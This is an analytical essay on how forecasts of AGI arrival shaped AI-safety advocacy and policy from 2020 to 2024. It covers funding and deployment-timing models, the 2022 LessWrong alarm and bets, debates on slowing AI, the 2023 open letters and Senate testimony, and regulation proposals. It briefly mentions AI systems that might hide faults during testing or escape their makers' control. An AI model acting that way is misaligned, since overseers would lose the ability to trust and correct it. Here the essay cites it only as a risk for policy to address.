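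A campaign uses up the group's money and goodwill even if the policy comes too late. Suppose a law would do 40 units of good if it came in time, and the campaign for it would use up 34 units' worth of money and goodwill. With a ten-year lead time, the expected benefit is about 36 units on the 2020 forecast and 31 on the 2022 forecast, so the nearer date turns a slightly worthwhile campaign into one not worth running. Shorter timelines can therefore be a reason to drop slow policies in favour of quick ones.

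### Building the capacity to act

A group that does not know which law to ask for can still prepare to act quickly by training people, gaining the trust of officials and helping governments understand the technology. Ord thought political influence and advocates were especially safe investments, because people could direct them at whatever problem turned out to matter. Muehlhauser recommended this kind of preparation in 2021, when he advised building up skills and credibility.

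In the model, the capacity to move quickly shortens a policy's lead time. Under Cotra's 2020 forecast, cutting the lead time from ten years to three makes a policy of the same quality worth about 8% more. Under her 2022 forecast, which has a nearer date, the gain is about 20%, more than twice as much. A group can start building this capacity without settling on a rule.

But capacity also takes time to build. When a moderator of the Effective Altruism Forum highlighted Ord's essay again in January 2026, one commenter argued that the movement should have put more into growth and less into research over the previous decade, because it still lacked the talent and power needed to tackle large problems.

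Several models calculate how fast a philanthropist should spend money on AI risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* compares spending on research now, in case AGI comes soon, with investing the money to buy more research later. If AGI is very unlikely in the coming decade, the best choice in the model is to invest everything. If the median date is within a few decades, the best choice is to spend about 3% of the capital each year, then less if that date passes without AGI.

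Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* compared the best spending schedule with a low constant rate. If AI safety is of medium difficulty, the best schedule does 12% better than the constant rate with a median AGI date of 2050, 15% with 2040 and 39% with 2030. Cook (2022) extended the model to estimate the value of knowing the right timeline, and found that planning for too much time is a worse mistake than planning for too little. A funder who is nearly certain of medium timelines and then switches to short ones gains 40% by changing the spending plan, while one who makes the opposite correction gains 20%.

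These results support preparing for an early date more than they support any particular law. A funder can spend a little more each year and stop if the money achieves nothing, but a legislature tends to pass a major law once and leave it in place for years.

### When to deploy superintelligence

Other writers have made similar calculations about when to deploy superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the danger of deploying it too early against dangers it could help prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The rule is to wait until the yearly proportional gain in the chance of a safe deployment falls to the background rate of extinction. The rule for starting a campaign has the same form, but its hazard is the arrival of AI, while Binder's is everything else that might destroy humanity during the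 delay.

Binder's example assumes a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year and a deployment risk that falls by 10% a year. On these assumptions, humanity should deploy the system once the deployment risk has fallen to about 1%. Individual actors may be less patient. By the same formula, a government that put its own chance of destruction at 1% a year would accept a deployment risk of about 9%. Binder concluded that spreading safety techniques could increase the danger if they make deployment attractive to a selfish actor before it is worthwhile for humanity.

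*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) also favours delay in most cases. Its guess is that a superintelligent system built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would reduce this by about one percentage point. Using Ord's estimates from *The Precipice*, it puts the existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 per century and from all natural causes at 1 in 10,000. On these figures, a year's delay would prevent far more risk than it added. The paper's strongest argument for speed is that an aligned superintelligence might help to control the risks from other new technologies, such as synthetic biology.

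Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, concluded that much less delay is justified if only the interests of people alive today count. He compared humanity to a heart patient who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. Bostrom assumed that people have 40 years left to live on average, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence cured ageing. On those numbers, launching superintelligence immediately gives a longer life expectancy than never launching it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If success would extend the average remaining life only to 60 years, the limit falls to 33%.

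People can also launch AGI later, after more safety work. Bostrom found that if the risk falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about eight months when the risk starts at 20% and a little over nine years when it starts at 50%. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, it is better to launch at once even when the risk starts at 50%, because waiting reduces it so little. Very fast safety progress also shortens the best delay, because the risk soon becomes acceptable.

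With the risk falling by 10% a year, the best time to launch in Bostrom's basic model is when the risk is about 19%, compared with about 1% in Binder's example. Most of the difference comes from the losses counted from waiting. Bostrom assumes that about 2.5% of living people die each year, and counts each death as a loss that an earlier launch might have prevented. Binder counts only human extinction, with a chance of 0.1% a year. Bostrom did not analyse the interests of future generations, but noted his earlier finding that counting them could justify even very long delays if these reduced existential risk. Among people alive today, he thought the old, the sick and the poor had more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable.

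A more detailed version of the model, also in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, separates the years before AGI is possible from a deliberate pause before anyone deploys it. Bostrom assumed that safety research would go much faster once researchers had the system to study. He therefore advised being "swift to harbor, slow to berth" and favoured short pauses before deployment, usually of months or a few years.

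In this version, a nearer date can make the best pause longer. Suppose the risk starts at 80% and falls by 5% a year until AGI becomes possible. If AGI is ten years away, the best pause is 1.3 years. If it is five years away, the best pause is 2.2 years, and if it is already possible, 6.3 years. With less time beforehand, more of the safety work has to happen during the pause. Somebody would also have to be ready to start the pause at short notice, which is another reason to build capacity early.

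Bostrom did not think his models supported any specific policy, and he listed many ways a pause could backfire. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Badly designed rules could create paperwork without reducing the danger, and warnings of harm that never occurred could discredit the people who gave them. In each case, a premature attempt would make later ones less likely to work, which the simple waiting rule does not account for.

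## Timelines in the AI safety community's own arguments, 2022 to early 2023

In 2022, forecasts that AGI would arrive sooner gave people who worried about AI a possible argument for acting quickly. Some of them used it, but several of the best-known texts in which they urged one another to slow AI down or press for regulation included no new forecast. The writer who most closely linked a forecast to a call for action withdrew the call within days.

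### An alarm and its retraction

In early April 2022, an anonymous user of the forum LessWrong called on the leaders of effective altruism to "pull the short-timelines fire alarm". The user thought there was a more than 30% chance that crunch time had already begun and that AI systems would become extremely dangerous between 2025 and 2029. Marginal Revolution's *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022), a post on an economics blog, shared the warning with readers outside the community and linked to the four results behind it: PaLM, the image generator DALL-E 2 and two others that researchers had announced on Twitter.

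All four had come out within about a week. The author argued that together they supplied much of what an AI system would need to plan in the real world as well as DeepMind's AlphaGo program plans in Go. Combining them probably would not work immediately, but it might after five years of research by many groups. An earlier version of the post had called it "quite likely" that AGI was two to five years away, but the author weakened this claim while readers were questioning it.

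The author wanted effective altruists to switch together to a campaign for limits on the use of computing power. The first version called for advocacy to the public, but the author soon changed this to advocacy among AI researchers. The author argued that a faster switch would give the movement a better chance of reaching every major AI lab in the United States, Britain and China. In the comments, the author suggested monitoring the supply of chips so that nobody could assemble a data centre's worth of them unnoticed, and creating a stigma like the one against experiments on humans. The author thought these measures would easily gain a decade.

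Even this argument depended less on its short timeline than it seemed to. One reader put the chance of danger within three to seven years at about 10% and concluded that most organisations should keep planning for longer timelines. The author replied that the world needed global coordination as soon as possible even if it was lucky enough to have 15 years. The short timeline explains the urgent tone, but the author would apparently have favoured a similar campaign with a longer one.

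Many critics objected more to the plan than to the forecast. One, who knew several of the movement's leaders and was also upset by the week's news, pointed out that the post didn't contain a plan. This critic feared that the movement would use up its influence on a complicated scheme with no real chance of working. Another expected that if the alarm succeeded, governments would want to look as if they were doing everything they could, and so would rush to pass poorly targeted bans and transfer power from researchers to agencies.

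The author had also claimed there was no risk of crying wolf, because AI would change society so visibly within three years that nobody who gave the warning would lose credibility. A third critic answered that many technologies change society, and that this is very different from a 30% chance of catastrophe. The author had not named any event whose absence would show the warning was wrong.

Two other replies used the short timeline as an argument against the campaign. One commenter argued that public opinion changes slowly, so people with little time should go straight to decision-makers. Another said that controlling nuclear weapons had required a huge inspection system that took a long time to build, and doubted that governments could build one for AI in so few years.

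On 10 April 2022 the author retracted the post, calling it "rash and ill-conceived" and admitting that it had no clearly defined goals. The author still stood by the post's probabilities for AGI, but no longer thought that leaders should sound the alarm, which now seemed unlikely to lead to a careful, coordinated effort.

Talk of very short timelines was spreading faster than actual forecasts. *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines*, a question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum that month, complained that worried people weren't saying how short their timelines were. The writer could believe, from the way they talked, that they meant 10 to 20 years, 5 to 10, or even 2 to 3, so people who wanted to help could not tell what kind of plan they needed.

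Leong drew a different conclusion from the same four results. On 12 April, in the post reporting that the Metaculus forecast had dropped to 2036, Leong wrote that people should prepare for short timelines, for example by speeding up alignment work as much as possible, but did not mention policy. Both writers gave the nearer date as their reason for acting, but they could not tell from that date whether a researcher or a campaigner would achieve more in the time left.

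### Betting on the forecast

On 9 April, the day before the retraction, Barnett and Besiroglu (2022), in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, called the three-to-seven-year claim "strongly overstated". They worried that it would push the movement's leaders into something hasty, and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. They chose seven milestones:

- a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU
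- a score above 90% on MATH
- a score above 80% on a set of competition-level programming problems
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a single training run that used more than 10^30 FLOP or $1 billion worth of hardware
- a robot that could reliably load and empty a dishwasher at close to human speed
- a self-driving Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

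Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet that no more than one of these milestones would happen by the start of 2026, at even odds, or by the start of 2030, at three to one. Two people accepted. Tomás B. put up $500 against their $500 on the 2026 bet, and Nathan Helm-Burger put up $1,500 against their $500 on the 2030 bet. The 2030 bet made sense only for someone more than 75% sure that at least two of the milestones would happen by then.

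Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023 and Besiroglu on 23 December, both long before the deadlines. In a retrospective, Barnett concluded that they had chosen most of the milestones badly. When he finally looked through the MATH problems, he estimated that about 80% of them needed only routine calculation. Training compute was also already growing fast enough to reach the training-run milestone in time. He had expected to lose the 2030 bet when he made it, but at those odds he needed only a 25% chance of winning.

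The concessions support the alarm author's view that AI was improving fast, but they don't settle whether crunch time had begun. A reader pointed out that someone who gave a 30% chance to imminent danger could reasonably refuse both bets, because even the better one required a probability above 50%. Barnett disagreed because he thought an AI close to being extremely dangerous ought to find the tasks in the bets easy, so anyone who took the danger seriously should have given the milestones a much higher probability than 30%. The alarm's author thought this didn't hold for the physical tasks, since an AI could become dangerous through its skill at software engineering while still being unable to drive a car.

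Barnett's forecasts depended heavily on the definition of AGI. Over two years, his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams moved from about 2030 to 2025. His date for AI that radically transforms human life moved from about 2070 to 2047, with the 2047 date allowing for delays from regulation and war. In *Updating my AI timelines*, he leaned towards transformative AI before 2039 if no such delays occurred and his basic assumptions were right.

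Another reader objected that Barnett and Besiroglu were answering the wrong question. The reader argued that even if AGI would not arrive before 2030, effective altruists might need to act immediately, for instance by starting to plan a very large alignment project.

Later commenters were more sympathetic to the post's alarm. In 2023 one called its sentiment "entirely warranted" but doubted that the plan would have helped. Three years after the post, another wrote that it had been right and the pushback wrong, because the people who disagreed had lost their bets and ChatGPT had come out a month after the retraction (it was actually nearly eight months). Somebody replied that the author had been right to shorten timelines but hadn't proposed a concrete action. This seems fair. Later events have undermined the objections to the forecast much more than the objections to the plan, which nobody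 tried.

### Buying time

In November 2022, Akash, Thomas Larsen and Olivia Jimenez argued in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* that between 40% and 60% of alignment researchers should work on delaying dangerous AI. They estimated that only about 20% were doing so.

Most of this work would be persuading AI companies. Researchers would talk to the companies' staff about the risks, write papers that demonstrated theoretical dangers in real systems, and develop tests that could reveal dangerous behaviour before a model was released. If several companies took the risks seriously and had something definite to do about them, they might slow down together. The three had little experience of government and said very little about it. One reader worried that they were overlooking the power of the United States government, which had a huge budget and many allies.

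They gave a timeline only in a list of background assumptions: that AGI was likely within five to 15 years, that alignment was very difficult, and that the field was far behind where it needed to be. They mainly argued that a year's delay would give every alignment researcher another year.

A commenter called Emrik showed how to turn this into a simple test. Suppose N equally productive researchers have T years left. One of them contributes T years of work by doing research. If that person instead delays AI by d years, everyone together gains about N × d years of work. Delaying AI is therefore the better choice if:

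d > T / N

With 300 researchers, each year someone spends on buying time has to delay AI by at least 1/300 of a year, or a little over a day, to match a year of research. That figure is the same whether AGI is five years away or 50. If the field is growing, a delay is worth more when AGI is far off, because more people will be there to use the extra time. A short timeline still supports the proposal, because it makes it more likely that alignment research will be unfinished when AGI arrives.

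The test assumes that one person can cause a delay of that size. Another commenter, Linch, estimated that about 30,000 people were working to advance AI, a hundred times the number of alignment researchers. He argued that buying time might therefore be a hundred times less efficient on average. Emrik replied that the 30,000 made both kinds of work harder, so the effect cancelled out. Linch disagreed, arguing that AI companies would gladly adopt a cheap method of making their systems safe but would resist a request to stop building them.

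Others feared that the work would backfire. Max Clarke, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that clumsy outreach could both fail to buy time and turn mainstream AI researchers against later attempts, whereas failed technical research would leave things much as they were. Another reader wasn't sure technical research was any safer, since work begun for the sake of alignment had often ended up advancing AI. Jan Kulveit thought that anyone the post persuaded to switch was probably a poor fit for the job. The proposal looked to him like AI governance under a new name, by people who had not learned what the field already knew. David Johnston asked why the work wasn't simply called persuading AI researchers, since gaining time was only one possible benefit.

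Akash, Larsen and Jimenez had warned that many of these projects carried serious risks and would work only if done extremely well. In a later discussion, the alignment researcher John Wentworth pressed Larsen to name who needed to make particular decisions. Larsen said he mainly wanted OpenAI to stop publishing research that made AI more capable, though he did not expect it to. Beyond that, like Muehlhauser in 2021, he was preparing for decisions he could not yet specify. He hoped to improve the company's general understanding of the risks so that it would make better choices in a crisis he could not predict.

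### Slowing AI down without a date

The following month, Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued that people who feared AI might kill everyone had dismissed an obvious response, slowing AI down, as hopeless, even though they had spent years on the enormously ambitious project of designing a safe superintelligence. Grace wanted them to hold both ideas to the same standard. She tentatively favoured trying to slow AI in the near term, but she mainly asked people to think about it.

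Grace was the lead author of the AI Impacts surveys and had many forecasts available, but she gave no date for AGI. She instead cited the surveys to show that the median researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5% to 10%. The rest of her argument was about whether restraint was possible and what delay would achieve.

On the first point, she listed valuable technologies that societies had held back for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, human cloning and geoengineering. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though the disease killed 500,000 people a year. She also listed many ways to slow AI that did not require a world government. Researchers could agree to pause certain kinds of work, funders could move their money elsewhere, and governments could restrict the supply of chips.

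Grace also questioned the common claim that slowing down means losing a race. In her model, two players each decide whether to build AI. A player gives up 1 unit to build, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. She then supposed that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything. The table gives a player's expected result.

| | The other player builds | The other player abstains |
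|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Abstain | −10 | 0 |

Each player does best by copying the other, so if both abstain, neither has a reason to start building. With the same payoffs, building is always the better choice when the chance of disaster is below 45%, and never the better choice when it is above 90%. Grace stressed that she had made the numbers up. But the result depends on how dangerous AI is, not on when it arrives.

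Grace thought that even huge efforts at delay might gain only a couple of years, but that this could still be well worth it. In an extra year, some of the world's eight billion people might improve matters. Relations between countries may change, and public opinion can shift very quickly, as it did in February 2020 at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. These benefits would be available whether AGI was five years away or 30.

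A forecast would matter more to one objection Grace discussed, which was that people should save any delay until advanced systems exist to study. Bostrom later argued much the same. Someone who accepts this objection needs to know roughly when such systems will exist, and a nearer date favours starting the delay sooner. Grace found the objection plausible but didn't know of a decisive analysis.

She was less worried about ignorant regulators than critics of the alarm were. She argued that a government has to understand something to speed it up, but that badly designed rules often slow things down. That is a reasonable answer if any slowdown would help, but it is a weaker answer to the objection that a broad law might handicap the most careful developers and leave the others alone.

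The leader of PauseAI US, a group that lobbies for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models, later went further and argued in *Enough about AI timelines* that most news about timelines shouldn't affect what advocates do. The campaigner wrote that a strong proposal should survive small changes in the forecast, and that an idea every new estimate can overturn is probably too "finicky" to work on. The campaigner acknowledged that other policies may be more sensitive to the date, and that a good estimate can be useful for outreach.

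### Messages and policies

In 2021, Karnofsky asked readers to be vigilant and leave their contact details. In January 2023, he went further in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (Karnofsky, 2023), advising readers to explain the risks of AI to anyone who would listen, but warning them about messages that emphasised only the importance and "potential imminence" of powerful AI.

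Karnofsky described how warnings about AI could backfire. Someone tries to convince a friend that AI could become extremely powerful within their lifetimes and that building it carelessly would be dangerous. The friend accepts the first idea, which is easier to understand, before grasping the second, and sets out to help the right country or company build AI first. Karnofsky said he had seen this happen in several important cases, which he did not identify. He worried most about national security officials, whom he considered preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries.

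Karnofsky wanted people to explain how an AI system could turn against its makers, and why one that behaved well in tests might be hiding its faults. He also wanted them to insist that companies demonstrate a system's safety before releasing it. Companies could start with public commitments, which governments might later turn into laws and treaties. These standards were still "in their infancy", but he thought it was "not too early" to begin building pressure for them. This is a weak argument from timing, since he said that standards take time to develop but not how much time there is. On his account, a short timeline could be a good private reason to campaign but dangerous to lead with in public.

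Three months later, one of the most influential advocates of patience named the laws he wanted. Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*, recalled writing two years earlier that it was hard to know which policy goals would help. "Much has changed since then," he wrote, and he now had 12 that he thought would probably reduce the risk of catastrophe. Several applied to "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems:

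- Developers would need a licence to build frontier models, and would have to protect them from theft and submit them to independent testing.
- The government would restrict exports of the models, track the most advanced chips and license large collections of them.
- Chips would have built-in security features, and large data centres would have a means of rapid shutdown.
- Developers would have to report certain incidents, and the law would clarify their liability for harm.
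- Competition law would let companies cooperate on safety, and the government would fund research on alignment and information security.

Muehlhauser called the risk of an existential catastrophe "plausible and urgent" and adopted Karnofsky's general picture of the future, but he did not give a new date or say that his own timeline had shortened. He mentioned "recent AI advances and discussion" as the reason people had been asking him for ideas, but did not say exactly what had changed.

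He gave expert concern as his reason for regulating AI. He generally thought the United States regulated too much, but favoured ambitious rules for a technology when half the experts on it saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The result of AI Impacts' 2022 survey roughly meets this condition, if a 5% chance counts as reasonable. He added this explanation on 18 April, after publishing the list.

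Timelines appear in his notes as something that policy could affect. A year earlier he had weakly favoured subsidies for American chip-making and AI research, but he now leaned against them, partly because they would probably bring advanced AI sooner. He had not prioritised laws whose only benefit was to slow AI down. He cared more about being able to slow it later, during what he expected to be the most dangerous period, than about slowing it immediately. Licences and chip tracking would help create that ability. This fits the case for building capacity before a crisis, which does not require knowing when the crisis will come.

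Muehlhauser was still far from certain, and warned that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny, that any of them might be harmful, and that none was detailed enough to implement immediately. He also disclosed that he sat on the board of the AI company Anthropic, without pay or shares.

The economist Tyler Cowen accepted some of Muehlhauser's ideas if officials applied them loosely, but thought that security features on chips could lead to complete surveillance of computing. He also complained that nobody had properly modelled the fears behind the list. Muehlhauser's case did not depend on when general intelligence would arrive, but a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected on those grounds, calling any regulation "totally premature" because current systems were nowhere near general intelligence.

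The table shows how explicitly each text connects its timeline to the action it recommends. "Explicit" means the writer gives the date as a reason for acting, and "implied" means the writer only suggests that time matters.

| Text | Timeline | Recommended action | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong alarm, April 2022 | More than 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI in 3 to 7 years | Campaign among AI researchers for limits on computing power | Explicit, but soon retracted |
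| Barnett and Besiroglu, April 2022 | The alarm's claim is strongly overstated | Avoid hasty action | Implied |
| Leong, April 2022 | Metaculus median of 2036 | Speed up alignment research | Explicit |
| Akash, with Larsen and Jimenez, November 2022 | AGI likely in 5 to 15 years | Persuade AI companies to slow down | Implied |
| Grace, December 2022 | None | Consider slowing AI down | Absent |
| Karnofsky, January 2023 | No new date | Explain the risks and build pressure for safety standards | Implied |
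| Muehlhauser, April 2023 | No new date | Adopt 12 US policies, including licences for frontier models | Implied |

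## Timelines in the public letters, testimony and proposals of 2023

In 2023, people worried about advanced AI made their case to the public and to governments. Nine letters, statements and proposals from that year argue for urgency in very different ways. Some give a date by which AI could become far more powerful. Others rely on what existing systems could do, competition between AI companies, or the standing of the experts who signed.

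### Two letters without a date

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Fortune (2023) covered the letter on 29 March, when it had more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total later passed 31,000.

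The letter gave no date for AGI. It described AI systems as "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", citing OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and a paper that reported "sparks" of AGI in the model. It said the labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody could understand or reliably control. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The letter responded, "We agree. That point is now", which was its most direct link between timing and rules.

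Someone who expected AGI in 2060 could have signed this letter, because the propaganda and job losses it warned of did not require AGI. The six months were the length of the proposed pause, during which labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules, not an estimate of how much time was left. The letter did not explain why the right time to pause was after GPT-4 rather than after an earlier or later model. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute stressed that it was not asking anyone to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on sale.

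The second letter was a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced it on 30 May. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

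The one-sentence statement contained no date, evidence or policy, so its influence came from the people who signed it. Its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war also made a date less necessary, since governments prepare for both without knowing when they might happen. A short preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), mentioned "important and urgent risks" but described the statement's purpose as opening up discussion.

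### OpenAI's ten years

Eight days before that statement, OpenAI made almost the opposite argument to the pause letter. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that it was "conceivable that within the next ten years" AI systems would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations of the day.

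The three executives gave this prospect as a reason for rules: "Given the possibility of existential risk, we can't just be reactive." They thought the world would "eventually" need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to inspect any AI project above a certain level of capability or computing power. Companies could begin by voluntarily adopting some of its likely requirements, and individual countries could follow. The leading developers might also agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grew each year.

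OpenAI deliberately excluded existing systems from its proposal. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever thought the risks of these systems were similar to those of other internet technologies, and did not want licences or audits for models far below the level they feared. While the pause letter called for immediate limits on GPT-4's successors, OpenAI's approach let the company keep selling its products as governments prepared for more powerful systems. That was convenient for OpenAI, but the distinction between present and future systems is reasonable. The executives also thought superintelligence would be very difficult to stop, because the cost of building it was falling and more groups were trying.

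Their ten-year date supports only mild urgency. They wrote that it was "a good time to start thinking" about superintelligence, and did not estimate how long it would take to set up an international agency. If that took more than ten years, their own forecast would have been a reason to start at once.

### Hinton and Bengio expect human-level AI sooner

Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In an interview that The New York Times published on 1 May, he said he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but no longer thought so. Two days later he wrote on Twitter that he now predicted 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence". He added that nobody really knew, and that this was a reason to worry immediately.

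He was one of a handful of prominent researchers who in the previous six months had moved their estimates from decades to potentially a few years, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*.

Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, explained his revised timeline more fully to a subcommittee of the United States Senate on 25 July. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) defines human-level AI as AI that equals or exceeds people on most cognitive tasks. Bengio had previously thought it was plausibly between "a few decades and a century" away, but now thought the plausible range was "within a few years to a couple of decades". He reported that Hinton and Yann LeCun, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, agreed.

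He had changed his mind because he was surprised by how much more capable AI became when developers applied familiar methods, rather than new ones, to far more data and computing power. He thought AI systems had mostly mastered intuition but still lacked some aspects of reasoning, and his own research suggested that a breakthrough on these might be close.

Bengio then made the most explicit argument from timing in the nine texts. He wrote that a timeframe of about five years was "particularly worrisome" because scientists, regulators and international organisations would probably need much longer to deal with the threats. In his spoken statement, he asked for work on licensing, safety research and defences against rogue AI to begin "preferably in the coming months".

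Bengio's argument depends on the early end of a very wide range. He did not say how likely he thought five years was, or how many years regulators would need, so even a senator who accepted his whole argument could not have told whether the chance of being too late was 2% or 30%. He also gave reasons to act that did not depend on a date. He wrote that no existing advanced system was demonstrably safe against loss of control, and that governments should not wait for a crisis before acting. He told the senators that good regulation might reduce the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100", but did not show the calculation.

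### Amodei's forecast of misuse

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, testified at the same hearing and gave a much nearer date for a different danger. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (Amodei, 2023) divided the risks of AI into three periods. Short-term risks, such as bias and misinformation, already existed or soon would. Medium-term risks would arrive in two to three years, when AI might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse it on a large scale. Long-term risks would come from much more autonomous systems and, at the extreme, included a threat to humanity as a whole.

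He reached the medium-term date by extrapolation. The power of an AI system, he wrote, depends roughly on three quantities multiplied together:

- the number of chips used to train it, which was growing two- to fivefold a year
- the speed of those chips, which was doubling every one to two years
- the efficiency of the algorithms, which was doubling every year.

Multiplying these rates gives growth of between about 6 and 20 times a year, or between 32 and 400 times in two years. This wide range includes the 10.7 times a year that Alexander later reported when he checked Cotra's forecast. Amodei concluded that Congress should "skate to where the puck is going" and make policy for the technology that would exist in two or three years.

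Anthropic had also spent six months with biosecurity experts, studying whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Some of the steps required knowledge that people could not find in textbooks or through Google. The systems of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei thought a straightforward extrapolation suggested a substantial risk that AI systems would be able to fill in all of them within two to three years.

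This forecast is better grounded than the dates for human-level AI, because Anthropic had tested real systems on a particular task. But it still assumes that more computing power will produce a specific new ability, which the scaling laws do not establish. The public also could not check the tests, because Amodei described them only in outline and offered senators the details in private.

Amodei's written testimony gave no date for AGI. He said the long-term risks were hard to approach through policy because they were "abstract and distant", and suggested tackling nearer risks first as practice. Under questioning, he said the risks from truly autonomous models were more than two to three years away, but "might not be a whole lot more than that". Later in the hearing he put them at "some unspecified period" after the biological risks.

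He told the senators to aim to put restraints on AI systems in place in 2025 or 2026, and said there was some chance they would be needed even in 2024. He thought the United States' effort to bring chip manufacturing home from Taiwan would take five to seven years, while the dangerous uses of AI might be two to three years away. He mainly wanted compulsory safety testing of new models, both during training and before release, and accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially.

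### What the senators heard

The official transcript of the hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, merging these different forecasts into one. In his opening remarks he told the witnesses that several of them had put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and added that it might be less. Later he turned to "superhuman AI", which could invent a pandemic virus or poison a city's water supply on its own. He thought the witnesses all agreed that this was "perhaps just a couple of years away", and that it argued for urgency.

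None of them had said so. Blumenthal had merged Amodei's forecast of two to three years, which was about people misusing AI, with Bengio's forecast for human-level AI, which ranged up to a couple of decades. Both men restated their views when they replied, but neither directly corrected him. Bengio stressed that there was "a lot of uncertainty" because nobody can predict research.

Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, the third witness, gave no date for AGI. In his written statement, published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he asked how people could keep power over entities that would "eventually" become more powerful than themselves. He told the senators that many researchers saw AGI "on the horizon", and that chatbots were one part of what it would require. He based his case for regulation more on the unsolved problem of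 control and on the scale of investment. By the figures he had seen, AGI start-ups were receiving about $10 billion a month, around ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation. He wanted regulators to force unsafe systems off the market, to give companies a strong reason to spend some of that money on safety.

Blumenthal had reasons to act quickly that did not depend on these forecasts. He said that Congress had waited too long to regulate social media and that the 2024 election was approaching. He rejected a pause as unrealistic in what he called a gold rush.

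### Proposals for regulation

About two weeks before the hearing, 24 researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies had proposed a system of regulation that did not need a forecast of AGI. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. They thought that the models of the time did not yet appear to qualify, but that regulators should assume the next generation might. They thanked Karnofsky and Muehlhauser for comments or ideas.

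"Frontier AI Regulation" gave three reasons for acting before the danger was visible. First, new abilities can appear suddenly as developers scale up a model, and users can discover others long after its release. Second, nobody could reliably stop people from misusing a model once it was in use. Third, models spread quickly, so criminals may have a copy of a dangerous model by the time a regulator has proof that it is dangerous. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had built a system that outperformed it, and users had posted Meta's LLaMA model online within about a week of its limited release.

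In a footnote, Anderljung and colleagues cited the forecasters who had underestimated scores on tests such as MMLU, and warned that progress might again be faster than people expected. They treated the forecasters' poor record as a reason for caution, without offering new dates.

They also took the case for waiting more seriously than any of the other writers did. Acting too early, they wrote, "could risk ossification", meaning that rules written for one generation of models might persist after they had stopped making sense. They therefore thought governments could start developing safety standards and collecting information from companies immediately, but that licences would be too heavy a burden on existing systems. Licensing would be justified only if there was evidence of a risk of large-scale harm and weaker measures looked inadequate. This fits the argument for building capacity before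 settling on a rule.

In October 2023, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and 21 others published a shorter and more urgent paper, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. They admitted that nobody knew how long it would take to develop the abilities AI still lacked, but thought people must take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform humans in many critical areas "within this decade or the next". They noted that the largest technology companies had enough cash to make their training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger.

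They then compared AI with climate change, which the world had taken decades to acknowledge and confront. "For AI, decades could be too long," they wrote, and society was "already behind schedule". They said governments should require companies to register their models and report incidents, and should be ready to license or pause the most dangerous systems. Until regulations were in force, AI companies should commit to specific safety measures to take if their models showed specific dangerous abilities. The paper relies more on timelines than *Frontier AI Regulation* does, but the researchers also argued that without regulation, competition would lead companies and countries to cut corners on safety.

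The journal Science published a revised version in May 2024, as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in which the researchers added a response to disputes over timelines. They proposed rules that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain levels of capability and relax if progress slowed, so that legislators could agree on them "despite disagreement and uncertainty about AI timelines". They also added that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early.

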